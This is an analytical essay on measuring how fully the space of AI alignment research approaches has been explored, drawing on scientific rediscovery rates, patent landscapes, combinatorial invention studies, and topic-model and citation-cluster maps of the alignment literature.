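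The estimate depends heavily on the period that the scooping rate covers. Hill and Stein's 2.9% is the chance of being scooped between depositing a structure and releasing it. If that takes four months and the risk is constant, the chance over a full year is about 8%, and only 17% of abandoned projects would still be unpublished after 20 years. That figure is probably too low, because rival teams often start work at about the same time for the same reason, so their chance of publishing would be highest while the first project is still under way.

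Clancy himself names two weak assumptions. The first is that the yearly chance stays constant. It could rise as related knowledge accumulates and makes the missing idea obvious, or fall as the field moves on to other problems.

The second assumption is that all ideas have the same chance of being found each year. Suppose instead that a tenth of ideas have a 20% chance and the rest have a 0.5% chance. The average is still about 2.5%, but after 20 years people will have found 99% of the popular ideas and only about 10% of the others. In total, 82% of ideas would still be missing, compared with 60% if every idea had a 2.5% chance. Clancy concludes that the main advances in science and technology would probably still be made without any one discoverer, but many of the minor ones would not.

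### How publication hides rediscovery

All these rates are hard to use as a measure of coverage, mainly because they come from science in which researchers read one another's work. Once an idea is published, the people most able to rediscover it are also the most likely to hear about it and work on something else. Suppose 40 of every 100 new proposals would repeat earlier ones, but literature searches stop 38 of those 40 before publication. Of the 62 proposals published, only two, or about 3%, are rediscoveries. A field with an enormous space of possible approaches and no literature searches could have the same rate.

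Patent records provide some direct evidence of this effect. In 2000 the US patent office began to publish most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent, which could take years. Lück and colleagues, whose study Clancy describes, found that the earlier disclosure led to 5–15% fewer later applications that conflicted with pending ones. Most such conflicts still occurred, though some of the later applicants may have known of the earlier invention and tried to adapt it.

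Over longer periods, examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of US patents as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such rejections end an application, for an upper estimate of about 8% of patents reinvented within a decade. This estimate could still be too low because it leaves out inventors who searched the records first and never applied.

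Researchers who discover a rival's work partway through may also change their own so that it no longer looks like a repeat. Hill and Stein found that teams scooped before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to release it than teams scooped afterwards. The teams scooped earlier also added more proteins to their papers, and were less likely to put "structure" in the title and more likely to use words such as "function" or "mechanism". A reader comparing the two papers might count two different contributions, although both teams had started on the same one.

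The protein studies are less affected by this problem because structural biologists are secretive. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication. Alignment researchers often post rough ideas online within weeks, which leaves little time for others to reach the same idea independently. A low rediscovery rate in alignment would therefore be weak evidence that the space of approaches is large.

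A protein also has one structure to find, so two teams that solve it have clearly done the same thing. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where papers on how a minimum wage affects employment can differ in their methods and settings. Alignment is more like economics in this respect, so the matching rule would matter much more than it does for proteins.

### Scientific communities cut off from each other

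War has occasionally cut off communication for long enough to show how researchers work when separated. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the two sides' scientists largely stopped meeting at conferences. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who found that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%.

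Iaria and colleagues also translated paper titles into English and measured how similar each one was to the five closest titles from the other side. Before the war, American papers were about as similar to papers from the Central Powers as to other American ones. Similarity between the two sides then fell each year until the war ended, and recovered only partly afterwards.

If the space of worthwhile research had been small, both sides should have kept arriving at the same topics. The divergence suggests that it was large, though the war also gave them different practical problems to solve. Titles show which topics people worked on, not what they found, so comparing them can't establish how many particular findings only one side had.

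The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran, whose work Clancy also reviews, describe a Moscow school around Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold that developed areas in which American mathematicians did comparatively little. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, despite asking everyone in the United States who might know the answer. After the barriers fell, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

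Important results did sometimes appear on both sides. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently showed that certain problems are "NP-complete", meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for a vast class of others. Lipton (2011) observes in *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos* that several well-known pairs of independent proofs came from people separated by language, culture or politics. He treats the proofs of a theorem as random arrivals among isolated researchers, an assumption that was more realistic before email.

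To turn these stories into a rate, Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet mathematics papers that had not reached the West and counting how many had an American counterpart. If 30 did, American mathematicians had found about 30% of what the best Soviet work contained. The reasoning is the same as in the Lincoln-Petersen estimate from two lists, and here the two groups really would have worked independently. The answer would still cover only ideas that at least one side had found.

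### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of without conceiving of others that fitted the same evidence well and that later scientists accepted. One of his examples is Darwin's theory of inheritance, in which every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material. He concludes from this record that present scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

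Critics reply that science today has far more people, better instruments and more systematic ways of searching. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may make modern researchers more conservative about which theories they pursue. His argument applies to alignment only with care, because a natural phenomenon has a true explanation whether or not anyone has thought of it, while there may be no workable approach to alignment left to think of. The field's record is also short, so there have been few chances to see what earlier researchers missed. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which appeared nine months after the ELK contest closed, is a possible example of something they missed.

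Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger approach the question from the other side. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), they prove that a failure to find alternatives to a theory can be evidence for the theory. They treat the number of suitable alternatives as unknown, along with the difficulty of finding them. The proof needs some assumptions:

- Failing to find an alternative is less likely when more exist, and more likely when they are harder to find.
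- The theory is less likely to be right when more alternatives exist.
- The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
- Once the number of alternatives is known, a failed search says nothing further about whether the theory is right.

They also assume that scientists are not already certain that infinitely many alternatives exist. A failed search then makes it more probable that there are few alternatives, which makes the theory more probable.

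The theorem gives only the direction of the change. The size depends on how hard the search is. Suppose a field thinks there is a 50% chance that no further approaches exist and a 50% chance that 20 do. If 20 exist, a year's search has a 10% chance of missing them all if they are easy to find and a 90% chance if they are hard to find. After a year without a new approach, the probability that none exist rises from 50% to 91% if the field knows the search is easy, but only to 53% if it knows the search is hard.

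If the field considers an easy search and a hard search equally likely, the probability that none exist rises to 67%. The probability that the search is hard also rises, from 50% to 63%, so the field also learns from its failure that it may be bad at searching.

To learn more, the field would need separate evidence about how hard approaches are to find. It could get some by asking capable newcomers to work on a problem without telling them about a known approach. A later failure to find anything new would carry more weight if nearly all of them found that approach, and would mean little if hardly any did. Even good results would apply mainly to approaches about as hard to find as the one withheld.

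### Reinvention in alignment research

Several alignment approaches build on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does. The idea already existed in other disciplines. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked the related question of which objectives would make a given controller the best possible one. In a 1987 study, the economist John Rust estimated a bus-maintenance manager's costs from his decisions about when to replace engines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell knew of economists' work on the same kind of problem and pointed to it when he introduced the term "inverse reinforcement learning" in 1998, so this doesn't count as an independent rediscovery.

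Economists had also anticipated some of the reasoning behind the quantilizer, which avoids pursuing the highest score on an imperfect measure. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that an employer who can measure only part of a job may do better to pay a fixed wage than a bonus, because a bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured part. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield discuss parallels between economic contracts and AI systems in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). The fixed wage and the quantilizer count as the same approach under a coarse matching rule, "put less pressure on an imperfect measure", but not under a rule that requires the same procedure.

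In October 2025 two teams published papers within days of each other on "inoculation prompting". Both proposed adding an instruction to the training prompts that openly asks for an undesirable behaviour found in the training data, which makes the model less likely to show that behaviour when the instruction is absent. Both papers use the same name for the method, so the teams had probably been in contact before publishing. They may still have had the idea independently, but only dated notes could show whether they did.

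These cases form a short list like Ogburn and Thomas's, so we can't use them to estimate how often rediscovery happens. To do that, a researcher would have to sample proposals at random, including obscure ones, and use a written rule to match them against earlier work inside and outside the field. The researcher would also need dated records showing when each proposal's authors had the idea and what they had read by then. For protein structures, the confidential archive provides most of this.

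The closest equivalent in alignment may be the applications to the Alignment Project's first round, since applicants wrote them at about the same time and mostly without seeing each other's. The UK AI Security Institute could draw 200 applications at random, have several people compare them with earlier work, and ask the applicants which of that work they had known about. If six were rediscoveries, the rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1–6%.

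Comparing the 200 applications with each other would be more informative, because applicants could not have avoided each other's unpublished ideas by reading the literature. If ten of the 19,900 possible pairs matched, the quick calculation from the student idea contests would give a total of about 2,000 approaches, or more if some approaches are much more popular than others. Some of the matches would occur because all the applicants had seen in the call for applications which problems the institute wanted to fund.

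## Patent landscapes and what transfers from them

Patent offices have examined, dated and classified millions of proposed solutions to technical problems. Companies and governments use these records to make patent landscapes, which are overviews of the patents in one field. Minesoft's *Landscape analysis in six steps* (2019), a vendor's guide, lists "discovering whitespace" among the common uses of a landscape. Whitespace is a part of the field where nobody has filed a patent, and analysts often read it as unexplored. A similar survey of alignment proposals might show where to look for new approaches, but only if its empty regions are ones that people have overlooked.

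### How analysts build a landscape

*Guidelines for Preparing Patent Landscape Reports* (Trippe, 2015), written for the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization, describes the usual steps in preparing such a report. One way to search is to skim patent titles, note the vocabulary and classification codes of the best results, and search again with those, repeating until a round turns up no new search terms. Trippe recommends recall (the share of relevant patents found) above 90% and precision (the share of results that are relevant) above 70%.

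The analyst then cleans the data by merging the different spellings of each applicant's name and grouping applications for the same invention in different countries into a patent family, so that each invention counts once. Next, the analyst sorts the families into categories. Patent examiners' codes rarely match the categories an industry uses, so Trippe prefers a list based on a subject expert's advice. The analyst can then count families by year, category and applicant, and sometimes draws a map. One mapping program compares the documents' wording, arranges clusters of similar documents in about 200 dimensions, and reduces the result to two dimensions.

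WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) is a patent landscape of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. It reports about 14,000 new patent families in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025.

A single applicant can distort these counts. The Japanese company SoftBank holds 2,985 of the families, more than anyone else. It filed nearly all of them in 2023, and they became public in 2025, making up about 16% of that year's increase. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT set off the boom, held only 35 filings in late 2025. WIPO suggests that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed, so a company's patent count can be a poor guide to how many ideas it has had.

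The categories can also hide new kinds of invention. WIPO assigned patent families to five types of model, and the 2025 counts for the five add up to about 26,300, so at least 30% of that year's families belonged to none of them. WIPO explains that some patents describe a use rather than a model, but a sixth type of model would also fall among these unassigned families. Changing labels can distort the counts too. Large language models are autoregressive models, which generate text one piece at a time, but applicants now seem to prefer the term "large language model", so the "autoregressive" category looks smaller than it is.

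### Reading a rise and fall as a life cycle

Analysts often read yearly counts as stages in a technology's life cycle. A few applicants file at first, then filings and applicants multiply, and later both level off and fall. The cumulative count follows an S-shaped curve, which analysts commonly fit with the logistic formula:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

N(t) is the number of filings up to year t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and m is the year in which the count reaches half the ceiling. A reliable estimate of K would show how many filings are still to come.

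The early part of the curve contains almost no information about the ceiling, K. Long before year m, the formula is close to Ke^(r(t − m)), so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives nearly the same numbers. For example, two fields with r = 0.5 could have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 filings, with midpoints in years 10 and 14.6. They would have about 47 and 50 filings by year 4, but about 990 and 9,400 by year 20.

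Many studies fit S-curves to patent counts, but studies that check the fitted curves against later filings are hard to find. Andersen used patent data to test whether technologies grow along S-curves, and described the S-curve as "still merely an image or metaphor" because there was so little evidence for it.

WIPO's figures show that a slowdown in patenting can reverse. In its 2024 report, WIPO noted slowing momentum in patents on generative adversarial networks, an older method in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes. Yearly patent families on the method then rose from 2,370 in 2023 to 5,245 in 2025, although their share of all generative AI families fell from about 17% to 14%. Families on generating molecules, genes and proteins fell by 24% in 2024 and nearly doubled the next year. Trippe also warns that a chart by filing year always dips at the end, even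 if filings haven't slowed, because most patent offices publish applications 18 months after filing.

Even a real decline might only mean that money or attention has moved elsewhere. Suppose alignment researchers make 200 proposals one year, 40 of them new, and 100 the next year, 20 of them new. Both counts halve, but the novelty rate stays at 20%, so a funder would be wrong to read the decline as saturation.

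### Old components and new combinations

A field can run out of new components long before it runs out of ways to combine them. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) looked for this pattern in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Examiners describe what is new in each patent with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. The study treated each code as a component and each distinct set of codes as a combination. If one patent has only code A, two have both A and B, and one has only B, the four patents contain two components and three combinations.

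New codes, new combinations and patents grew together until about 1870. After that, new codes became much rarer, and by the late 19th century inventors had used about 150,000 codes. New combinations grew in step with patents throughout the period, at about 60 per 100 patents.

Sample coverage, as ecologists use the term, is close to 100% for codes but only about 40% for combinations, because six in ten new patents still combine codes in a new way. The possible combinations are far from exhausted, since 161,000 codes form about 13 billion pairs.

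Both trends partly reflect how the patent office assigns codes. When it creates a code, it also applies it to older patents that fit, so a component can appear in the record long before anyone recognised it as separate. This makes recent decades look less inventive. The steady 60% could make them look more inventive than they were. Two patents match only if their codes are identical, and longer lists of codes are less likely to match exactly, even when the inventions are similar. Nearly half of 19th-century patents had a single code, compared with about 12% now.

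Youn and colleagues also checked how far apart the combined technologies were. Among patents with several codes, the share whose codes all came from one broad class fell to about 30% after the Second World War and has since risen to about 50%. Many of the new combinations are therefore variations within one area.

Alignment may be similar. Suppose alignment approaches are built from 30 components, such as human ratings, AI assistants and methods for reading a model's internal activity, and researchers already know all of them. The components form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so researchers who have tried 200 of these combinations have tried only about 4%. A funder who believed this could pay people who already know the components to combine them. If components were missing, the funder would have a better reason to recruit from other fields.

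A new combination of approaches may not add an independent chance of success, though. For example, debate and recursive reward modelling could both fail for the same reason, in which case combining them would probably not help.

### Measuring novelty from a patent's words

Classification codes can be too broad to show what is new in an invention, so Arts, Hou and Gomez (2020) used patent text instead in *Natural language processing to identify the creation and impact of new technologies*. They processed the titles, abstracts and claims of about 6.3 million US patents, though only part of the text was available for some older ones. For each patent filed since 1980, they counted the technical words that no earlier patent had used and the pairs of words that had never appeared together in an earlier patent.

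Only 10% of the patents introduced a new word, but 80% introduced a new pair of words. This gap resembles the one between codes and combinations. But an average patent contains 61 distinct technical words, which form 1,830 pairs, so most patents could hardly avoid introducing a new pair.

To validate the measures, Arts and colleagues found 259 patents on inventions that had won a Nobel Prize, a Turing Award or a similar honour. They matched each one with a patent from the same year that used similar words, then tested which measures could tell the two groups apart. Of the measures available when a patent is filed, the number of new word pairs worked best. The statistical model using this measure identified 73% of the award patents, and 65% of the patents it selected were award patents.

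That model scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also used each patent's length, citations, class and filing year, and it still scored about 0.66 when new word pairs were replaced with measures that added almost nothing. New word pairs therefore gave a real but modest improvement. Counting how often later patents reused the pairs raised the score to 0.79, but that information takes years to accumulate.

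Comparing the whole text with earlier patents worked less well, with a score of 0.68. One patent introduced the word "finfet" for a type of transistor that later won its inventor a national medal. By this measure, it was less distinctive than about 70% of patents filed that year. The measure can miss an important new component when the rest of the document uses familiar words.

Arts and colleagues also tested the measures on patents that the US office had granted but both the European and Japanese offices had rejected. These presumably contained little that was new. Word pairs and their later reuse again gave the best results. But both tests use unusually clear cases, so they don't show how often a new word pair in an ordinary patent signals a new idea.

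Newer language models may improve such comparisons. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) found that these models matched people's judgements of patent similarity much better than an older method based on weighted word counts.

### What alignment proposals lack

Patent landscapes depend on four things that alignment proposals lack.

| Patents | Alignment proposals | Effect on a landscape |
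|---|---|---|
| Examiners compare each application with earlier inventions | Reviewers assess some papers, but nobody has to check a post for novelty | Someone has to search for earlier versions of each proposal |
| The patent office maintains one classification and updates old records | Each author of a survey chooses categories | Counts from different surveys can't be compared directly |
| Dated claims state what the inventor is claiming | Papers and posts have dates but no formal boundaries | The person counting has to decide what the approach is |
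| A patent costs from $10,000 to five or ten times that | Posting an idea costs almost nothing | The number of posts says little about how seriously anyone takes an idea |

Alignment research usually has no equivalent of patent examiners, and this is the difference that matters most for measuring coverage. Patent examiners often disagree too, so some inventions are accepted in only one office. In the ELK contest, the organisers acted as examiners, and they could judge 197 entries because every entry addressed the same problem.

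A landscape of alignment posts may capture more of the rare ideas than a patent landscape does, because posting is easy. Companies tend not to patent ideas that look unprofitable, whereas an alignment researcher can post a speculative idea that nobody intends to develop.

Several steps of a patent landscape still work for alignment research, which has no patent office. Someone could search papers and posts, group the versions of each proposal into a family, have several people classify the families under a written matching rule, and count the families by year and research group.

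The search would need to meet a higher standard than Trippe's. A search that misses 10% of documents and returns 30% irrelevant ones can still show major trends, but estimates of what remains unseen depend on approaches that appear only once. With 1,000 search results at 70% precision, 300 would be irrelevant, and an inaccurate classifier might count many of them as approaches seen once. The relevant documents a search misses are also likely to use unusual vocabulary, and some of them may describe the rarest approaches.

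Text-based novelty measures would also work, since they need only dated documents, but they would mainly help choose which proposals to read first. In 1998, for example, a word count would have marked "inverse reinforcement learning" as new, despite the earlier work in economics.

### Why an empty region may be barren

A gap on a similarity map is particularly hard to interpret. Trippe points out that these maps have no real axes, because each document's position depends on its similarity to all the others. Readers therefore generally can't guess what kind of document would fill the gap.

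A grid whose rows list ways to judge a model's behaviour and whose columns list ways to change it is easier to read, because each empty cell stands for a specific combination. The combination may still be useless. Youn and colleagues give the example of a toothbrush that makes espresso. In alignment, combining a quantilizer with a rule that always takes the highest-scoring action would defeat the quantilizer's purpose.

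Other cells may be empty because people tried the combination and never published the failure, because a company kept it secret, or because another discipline describes it in different words. Only some of the remaining cells are likely to hold workable approaches that people have overlooked.

A funder could estimate how many empty cells are worth exploring by sampling them. Suppose a grid has 300 cells, 220 of them empty. The funder picks 40 empty cells at random and pays researchers to write the best proposal they can for each one. Other researchers then search for earlier versions of each proposal and try to find a fatal flaw in it. If six proposals survive both checks, about 33 of the 220 empty cells might be worth exploring, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 64. Surviving would not show that a proposal works, and a cell might fail only because the researcher assigned to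 it lacked the right idea.

The grid also has no row or column for a component that nobody has thought of. Mechanistic anomaly detection shows how hard it can be to recognise such a component even afterwards. Engineers had long used anomaly detection for other purposes, so the approach could count as a new combination of that technique and a model's internal workings. But if its heuristic arguments count as a separate component, the earlier grid was missing a row.

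## Topic models and citation clusters of the alignment literature

No official body classifies alignment proposals, but software can group the papers that contain them, either by similar wording or by citations to one another. Researchers have mapped AI safety papers in both ways. If new groups stopped appearing, the field might be running out of ideas, but the number of groups also depends on the software's settings and on which papers the analyst collected.

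### Two ways to group papers

To group papers by wording, an analyst first uses a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Si and colleagues used to compare ideas. A clustering program then looks for groups of papers with similar embeddings. In k-means, one of the simplest clustering methods, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k centres among the papers, assigns each paper to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its papers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

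BERTopic, a popular alternative, can find the number of groups automatically. *Decoding Funded Research* (2025) describes how it compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions, finds regions where documents lie close together, and picks out the words that distinguish each region. Documents between the dense regions can remain ungrouped.

Citation clustering groups papers by their citations rather than their text. It treats papers as points and citations as links, then finds sets of papers with many links to each other and few to the rest. Papers with different vocabularies can end up in the same cluster if they cite the same earlier work. But a relevant paper by an economist who had never heard of alignment would cite none of its literature, so it would probably fall outside every alignment cluster.

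### What saturation would look like

On a map of this kind, saturation should reduce the number of new groups per thousand papers. But programs that look for dense regions need a minimum group size. If the minimum is 20, a topic that makes up 1% of a field forms a group once the analyst has 2,000 papers, and a topic that makes up 0.2% needs 10,000. New groups would therefore keep appearing as the collection grew, even if nobody had started a new topic. A new approach would also form no group until it had 20 papers.

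New papers should also be closer to old ones as a field saturates, but this tends to happen in any growing collection because there are more old papers to be close to. For example, GPT-4o's product ideas came closer to human ones when the model generated more ideas. A fairer test would compare each year's papers with a random sample of earlier ones, using the same sample size every year.

A third possible sign is that alignment papers increasingly cite other alignment papers. Growth in the field also produces this pattern. Silva (2026) found in *Whose Safety?* that safety research rose from 0.5% of papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. An author who picked references at random from each year's conference papers would have cited safety research about 13 times as often in 2025 as in 2020. An analyst would need to compare the actual share of references to alignment papers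 with the share expected by chance.

Citations are also hard to interpret, since authors cite work they reject as well as work they use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship instead, partly because they consider citations a noisy sign of how researchers received a work.

### Five clusters in 2022

For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gathered about 6,000 documents. These included 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a website where alignment researchers share work), 1,326 posts from blogs and personal websites, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. The rest were 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 other manuscripts and 23 books.

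The analysis used only the forum posts and preprints. The combined number published each year grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, though the forum did not open until 2018.

Kirchner and colleagues used SPECTER, an embedding model for scientific papers, to turn each title and abstract into 768 numbers. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the first few paragraphs. They then ran k-means with k = 5 and looked at who had written the most in each cluster before naming it. SPECTER was trained on citations to place related papers near each other, so agreement between its map and a citation map would be weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods.

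| Cluster | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and formal theory |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people prefer and preventing systems from acting against it |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
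| AI governance | 383 | Political, economic, military and ethical questions |

The sizes add up to 3,201, somewhat more than the 2,845 articles listed for the two sources. The sizes measure the number of articles written, which can differ greatly from the number of ideas in them. For example, one researcher, Stuart Armstrong, wrote 154 of the 988 articles on alignment foundations.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective. Once an analyst has fixed the number of clusters, k, that number can't reveal a new topic. Suppose a field has five topics with 500 papers each, at positions 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a line, and a new topic then appears at position 100. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between papers and the centres of their clusters.

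If the new topic has five papers, the best solution with five clusters groups them with the topic at 40. If it has 50 papers, they get their own cluster and two neighbouring old topics merge. The analyst counts five clusters in both cases. Losing the five-paper topic is worse for measuring coverage, because the ecologists' estimates depend on approaches that appear only once or twice.

The number of arXiv papers in the study seemed to fall sharply after 2019, while the forum kept growing, but this apparent decline disappeared when Kirchner and colleagues expanded their dataset. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers they already had from other papers that these cited. Its AUC was 0.75, which means that it would rank the alignment paper higher 75% of the time when given one paper of each kind. They ran it on arXiv's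 artificial intelligence section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above their cutoff, more than six times the original 707.

An AUC of 0.75 is only moderate, so many of the added papers may not be about alignment. The classifier is also more likely to select papers that resemble known alignment research. Such papers would be unlikely to shift the clusters, so the clusters' stability after the addition is less encouraging than Kirchner and colleagues took it to be. A collection that grows this way will also tend to look more repetitive than the field is.

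### Georgetown's citation clusters

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains a map of science that groups papers by citation. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses this map to study robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness researchers try to keep systems from failing under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability researchers try to explain how models work inside. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people instead of receiving a fixed one.

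They first found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of their keywords and at least half the papers were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, they cut the list to 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped those in which less than 40% of papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

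| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 92% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 84% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 72% |

The shares combine estimates for individual clusters, each with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. For two of the reward-learning clusters, the study's appendix gives lower estimates than its main text, and using them would reduce reward learning's share to 63%. Toner and Acharya found reward learning an awkward fit because much of this work aims to make robots more responsive to their users.

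All three areas grew in the late 2010s, and robustness had almost no papers before 2014. But more than 70% of the robustness papers were in one cluster, almost all of it about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A funder who looked only at the growth in paper counts might have missed this concentration. Toner and Acharya suggest that the topic's prestige may have drawn people away from related problems.

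Citation clusters can also group very different work together. Toner and Acharya describe a cluster outside their eight, made up of 1,268 papers and books, 41% of which they judged relevant to AI safety. Its two most cited works were Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a technical paper that set out problems for machine learning researchers. The cluster also contained philosophy of intelligence and studies of public opinion. Researchers had cited these works together because they concerned the future of AI, so the cluster is little help in identifying which technical approaches exist.

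The number of new clusters each year is also hard to count. CSET updated its map in August 2021, before the study came out, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Toner and Acharya could only list the closest match for each on the new map. New papers change the links between old ones, so a new cluster may be a new line of research or an old one with different boundaries.

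### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies use much larger collections, though most are about the field's politics or divisions. Silva tested whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people, and used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. The model classified 2,182 as safety research and assigned each of these to one of 19 subdomains.

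Interpretability had 761 papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) had 422, and alignment training had 398, together 72% of the total. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about 33% in 2025, while a broad group of subdomains that includes attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations rose from 18% to 60%.

The largest change was in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agency are, which fell from 17.6% of papers to 0.6%. But Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the number on agent foundations rose from about six to about eight. Its share fell because other topics grew much faster.

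The 19 subdomains have the same limitation as a fixed k, because the model had to choose from that list and could not add a twentieth. High coverage of the list is therefore not evidence of saturation. If we treat the subdomains as species, two of them (biorisk and AI welfare) have one paper each, and the Good-Turing estimate of sample coverage is 99.9%. Every subdomain has at least one paper, so the share found is 100%.

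*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count published on the forum LessWrong, also reports growth. At three large machine learning conferences, the number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, and their share of accepted papers rose more than 25-fold. This growth does not show how many of the papers propose new approaches.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) sorted 497 alignment papers, 206 of them purely technical, with a topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together. Here too, the analysts set the number of topics in advance. The program also discarded any word or two-word phrase that appeared in only one abstract. This is a standard step because rare words are often noise, but it also removes the name of a new approach if only one abstract uses it.

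The closest thing to a novelty measure comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compared embeddings of AI safety papers with embeddings of AI ethics papers. The two literatures grew more similar over time, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. The study warns that the recent part of this trend may come from AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform. Any test of whether new alignment papers are more similar to old ones would have the same problem, because a shared writing style could make the embeddings more similar even if the ideas were not.

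Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and looked at authors with at least two papers. About 83% of co-authorships stayed within one community, although half of these authors had used keywords from both. If the two communities do work mostly apart, they are closer to two separate sources of ideas than to one. We would then learn more by comparing their approaches to a shared problem, such as how people can supervise complex systems, than by comparing the approaches of two groups of alignment researchers who read the same essays.

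### Distinct phrases in samples of equal size

*Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) notes that embeddings show which papers are similar but don't directly measure how broad a literature is. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) instead counts phrases in titles. A program splits each title at punctuation and at general words such as "using" or "study", and keeps at most the last three words of each phrase. It then counts the distinct phrases in a sample of 10,000 phrases, which come from about 3,000 articles.

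This is rarefaction, with phrases treated as species. Because the sample size is fixed, a year with more papers doesn't look broader just because it has more titles. Milojević applied the method to about 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. The number of articles grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold, but the number of distinct phrases per sample grew only by a factor of a few. Breadth also didn't always follow the number of papers. American physics journals published a fifth as many papers during the Second World War without becoming narrower, and the breadth of physics grew fastest in a period that included the 1970s, when the number of papers didn't grow.

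The measure is precise enough to reveal small data errors. Samples from the same year usually differ by 0.5–1.5%. A spike in astronomy for 1963 came from 46 medical articles that a database had listed under an astronomy journal.

Milojević also used the method to test whether large teams study topics that others miss. In physics, articles by teams of more than 100 people contained only 35% as many distinct phrases as an equal sample from the whole field. The large teams' topics could still have been different from everyone else's, so Milojević replaced some single-author articles in a sample with large-team ones. The number of distinct phrases fell immediately, which suggests that single authors already covered the large teams' topics. Someone could mix Alignment Forum posts with conference papers in the same way. A rise in distinct phrases would suggest that the two cover different topics,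 though it could also mean that they use different words for the same things.

The alignment literature is barely large enough for this method. At about 3.3 phrases per title, Silva's 2,182 safety papers would yield roughly 7,300 phrases, less than one full sample. Milojević used smaller samples of 3,000 phrases for the early years of physics and astronomy, and a sample that size takes about 900 papers. Silva's collection has 900 papers from 2020 to 2024 and 1,282 from 2025, so it would allow one comparison between the two periods.

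Small samples understate the differences between literatures, as they did with the beetles. Under Milojević's correction for physics, 2,000 distinct phrases in a small sample correspond to about 5,040 in a full one, and 2,400 correspond to about 6,690, so a 20% difference becomes 33%. Alignment titles would need their own correction, and nobody has enough titles to calculate it well.

Abstracts would help, because they contain about 20 times as much text as titles. Milojević tried samples of 50,000 phrases from astronomy abstracts and found much the same trend as in the titles. At that rate, about 750 alignment papers would fill a sample. For forum posts, the opening paragraphs could serve as abstracts and would work better than titles, since a title like "My research methodology" contains no technical phrase.

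Milojević's method doesn't merge synonyms. This matters little for trends if the share of synonyms stays constant, as Milojević assumes, but that share may change in a young field whose vocabulary is unsettled. Alignment would look broader if researchers gave old methods new names, and narrower if they agreed on a common vocabulary.

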